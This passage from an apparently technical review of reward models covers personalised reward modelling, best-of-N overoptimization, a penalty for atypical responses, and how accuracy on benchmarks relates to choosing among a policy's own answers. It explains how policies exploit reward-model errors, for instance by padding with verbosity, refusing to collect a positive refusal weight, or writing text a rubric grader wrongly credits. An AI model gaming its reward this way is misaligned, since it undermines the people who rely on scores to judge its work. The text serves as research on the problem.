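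Training fits $\theta$ and the raters' weights together, using comparisons labelled with an anonymous rater number. This joint optimization isn't convex, but the features stay frozen for a new person, so fitting $w_p$ to that person's answers is again logistic regression.

The test used simulated people, each of whom liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. The model was not given those properties. After 10 answers from a new person, it predicted about 70% of that person's other choices. Refitting only the last layer of an ordinary reward model did no better than leaving it unchanged. Training a model on everyone's pooled answers does little to preserve features on which people disagree, so new weights on its features can't recover those differences. Two large language models from 2024 did no better than chance when given the same 10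 answers in their prompts.

The simulated people suited the method because their preferences were exactly linear and free of mistakes. In a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues used other reward models as simulated raters and removed the examples on which these raters largely agreed. The personalised model matched or beat the alternatives in most cases.

Their theory also implies that a fixed number of answers measures the loss more accurately when it comes from more people. Suppose the model's loss varies between one person's answers with a variance of 0.2, and the average loss varies between people with a variance of 0.05. With $m$ raters who give $n$ answers each, the measured loss has a variance of $(0.2/n + 0.05)/m$. A thousand answers from a thousand people give a typical error of 0.016. A thousand answers from ten people give 0.072, and more answers from the same ten would hardly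 reduce it.

Barreto and colleagues suggest reading each learned feature as a criterion that people use. This reading needs caution because the data don't determine the individual features. For any invertible matrix $A$, including one that mixes the criteria, the features $A\varphi$ with weights $(A^\top)^{-1}w_p$ give every person the same rewards as $\varphi$ with weights $w_p$.

Gao and Yang take an intermediate approach. They compress the embedding to 20 numbers, sort the comparisons into five clusters and fit one set of weights per cluster. They tested the clustering with simulated raters, half of whom wanted answers a child could follow, while the other half wanted answers only a specialist could follow. In one cluster, 93% of the comparisons came from the first group, and in the other, 96% came from the second.

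### Optimising a policy against the reward

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-$N$ selection, in which a language model writes $N$ responses and the program returns the one with the highest score. As $N$ grows, rare mistakes in the reward model matter more. Suppose one response in 200 contains something that earns an undeserved top score. The chance that at least one such response appears and is selected is 8% with 16 responses and 92% with 512.

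Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large reward model stood in for people, smaller reward models learned from its answers, and the policies then optimised the smaller ones. The score under the large model rose and then fell. For best-of-$N$, the curve had roughly the form

$$R = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln N - \tfrac{N-1}{N}}$$

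where $d$ measures how far the selection moves the policy from its starting point, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and is back at zero at twice that distance. If the peak were at $N = 16$, all the gain would be gone at about $N = 4{,}200$. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem, as Yang and colleagues note.

An error in the weights of a linear reward isn't enough to cause such a fall. Suppose the features of the responses are normally distributed with equal variances, and the learned weights have a cosine of 0.6 with the true ones. The best of 16 responses under the learned reward then has an average true reward of 1.06 standard deviations, and the best of 512 has 1.83. Perfect weights would give 1.77 and 3.04. The loss from the wrong weights grows with the number of responses, but the true reward keeps rising. For it to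 fall, high scores must come from unusual responses on which the reward model makes errors that it doesn't make on typical ones.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, therefore penalise unusual responses. Their method adapts to neural rewards the pessimism that Zhu and colleagues proposed for linear ones. Using only typical responses, they train a small network to predict the activations of one of the reward model's layers. The network's prediction error is small for text like its training data and larger for other text, so they subtract a multiple of that error from the reward. The table shows the share of correct answers at the best $N$ and at $N = 512$.

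| Task | Reward only | Penalty only | Reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K, the only task whose questions the small network had trained on. On the other two tasks, choosing the most typical response and ignoring the reward model worked best, so using the reward model made results worse. Many BigBench-Hard questions are multiple choice, and guessing would beat 1.7%, so the responses with the highest scores probably often failed to give an answer in the expected form.

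Yu and colleagues also prove, for linear rewards under strong assumptions, that the advantage of pessimism grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{\log N}$. In the normal example, the gap between the learned and the perfect weights likewise grows, from 0.71 to 1.22.

Designed features change which mistakes a policy can exploit. ArmoRM's correction removes the correlation with verbosity only on the reference data, and a policy in training may write long answers of a kind those data don't contain. A hybrid head with a positive weight on refusals lets a policy raise its score easily by refusing, though a reader can see that weight and limit it. A rubric's score has a maximum, so a response that already meets every criterion gains nothing from exaggerating one of them. The policy can still learn to write responses that the grader wrongly marks as meeting a criterion. It can also neglect whatever the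 rubric leaves out, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes.

### Accuracy and the choice among a policy's own responses

Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that picking the reward model with the highest benchmark accuracy is an unreliable way to avoid these problems, even at $N = 16$. They split a set of edited captions into two halves, one with edits that a standard image–text model could easily detect and one with edits it could hardly detect, and trained a linear head on each. The heads scored 60.3% and 59.7% on the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench that response length doesn't distort, but differed by 6.4 points on the part of VL-RewardBench about invented image content.

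The heads' benchmark ranking also didn't match how well they selected among a policy's own answers. On a set of hard questions about images, the head on the 2-billion-parameter model picked correct answers 3.6 points more often than the head on the 8-billion-parameter model, although the larger model's head scored higher on VL-RewardBench. Neither head was significantly better than a judge that uses the probability a language model assigns to each answer, which needs no reward training. On established maths and knowledge tests, where the policy's most common answer is usually right, a majority vote beat the trained heads by 1.4 to 3.8 points.

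Benchmark pairs mostly contrast responses from other models, whereas selection requires telling one policy's good answers from its bad ones. Li and colleagues therefore retrained the head on 3,462 pairs of the policy's own responses, using automatic checks to mark them as right or wrong. Choosing captions with the new head reduced the share that mentioned absent objects by 5.1 percentage points compared with the policy's default captions. The earlier heads had not improved on those defaults. Li and colleagues used the same kind of check to label the training pairs and measure the result, so the gain may not extend to other caption errors. On VL-RewardBench, the new head scored 61.5%, below both the heads it replaced (66.9% and 68.2%).
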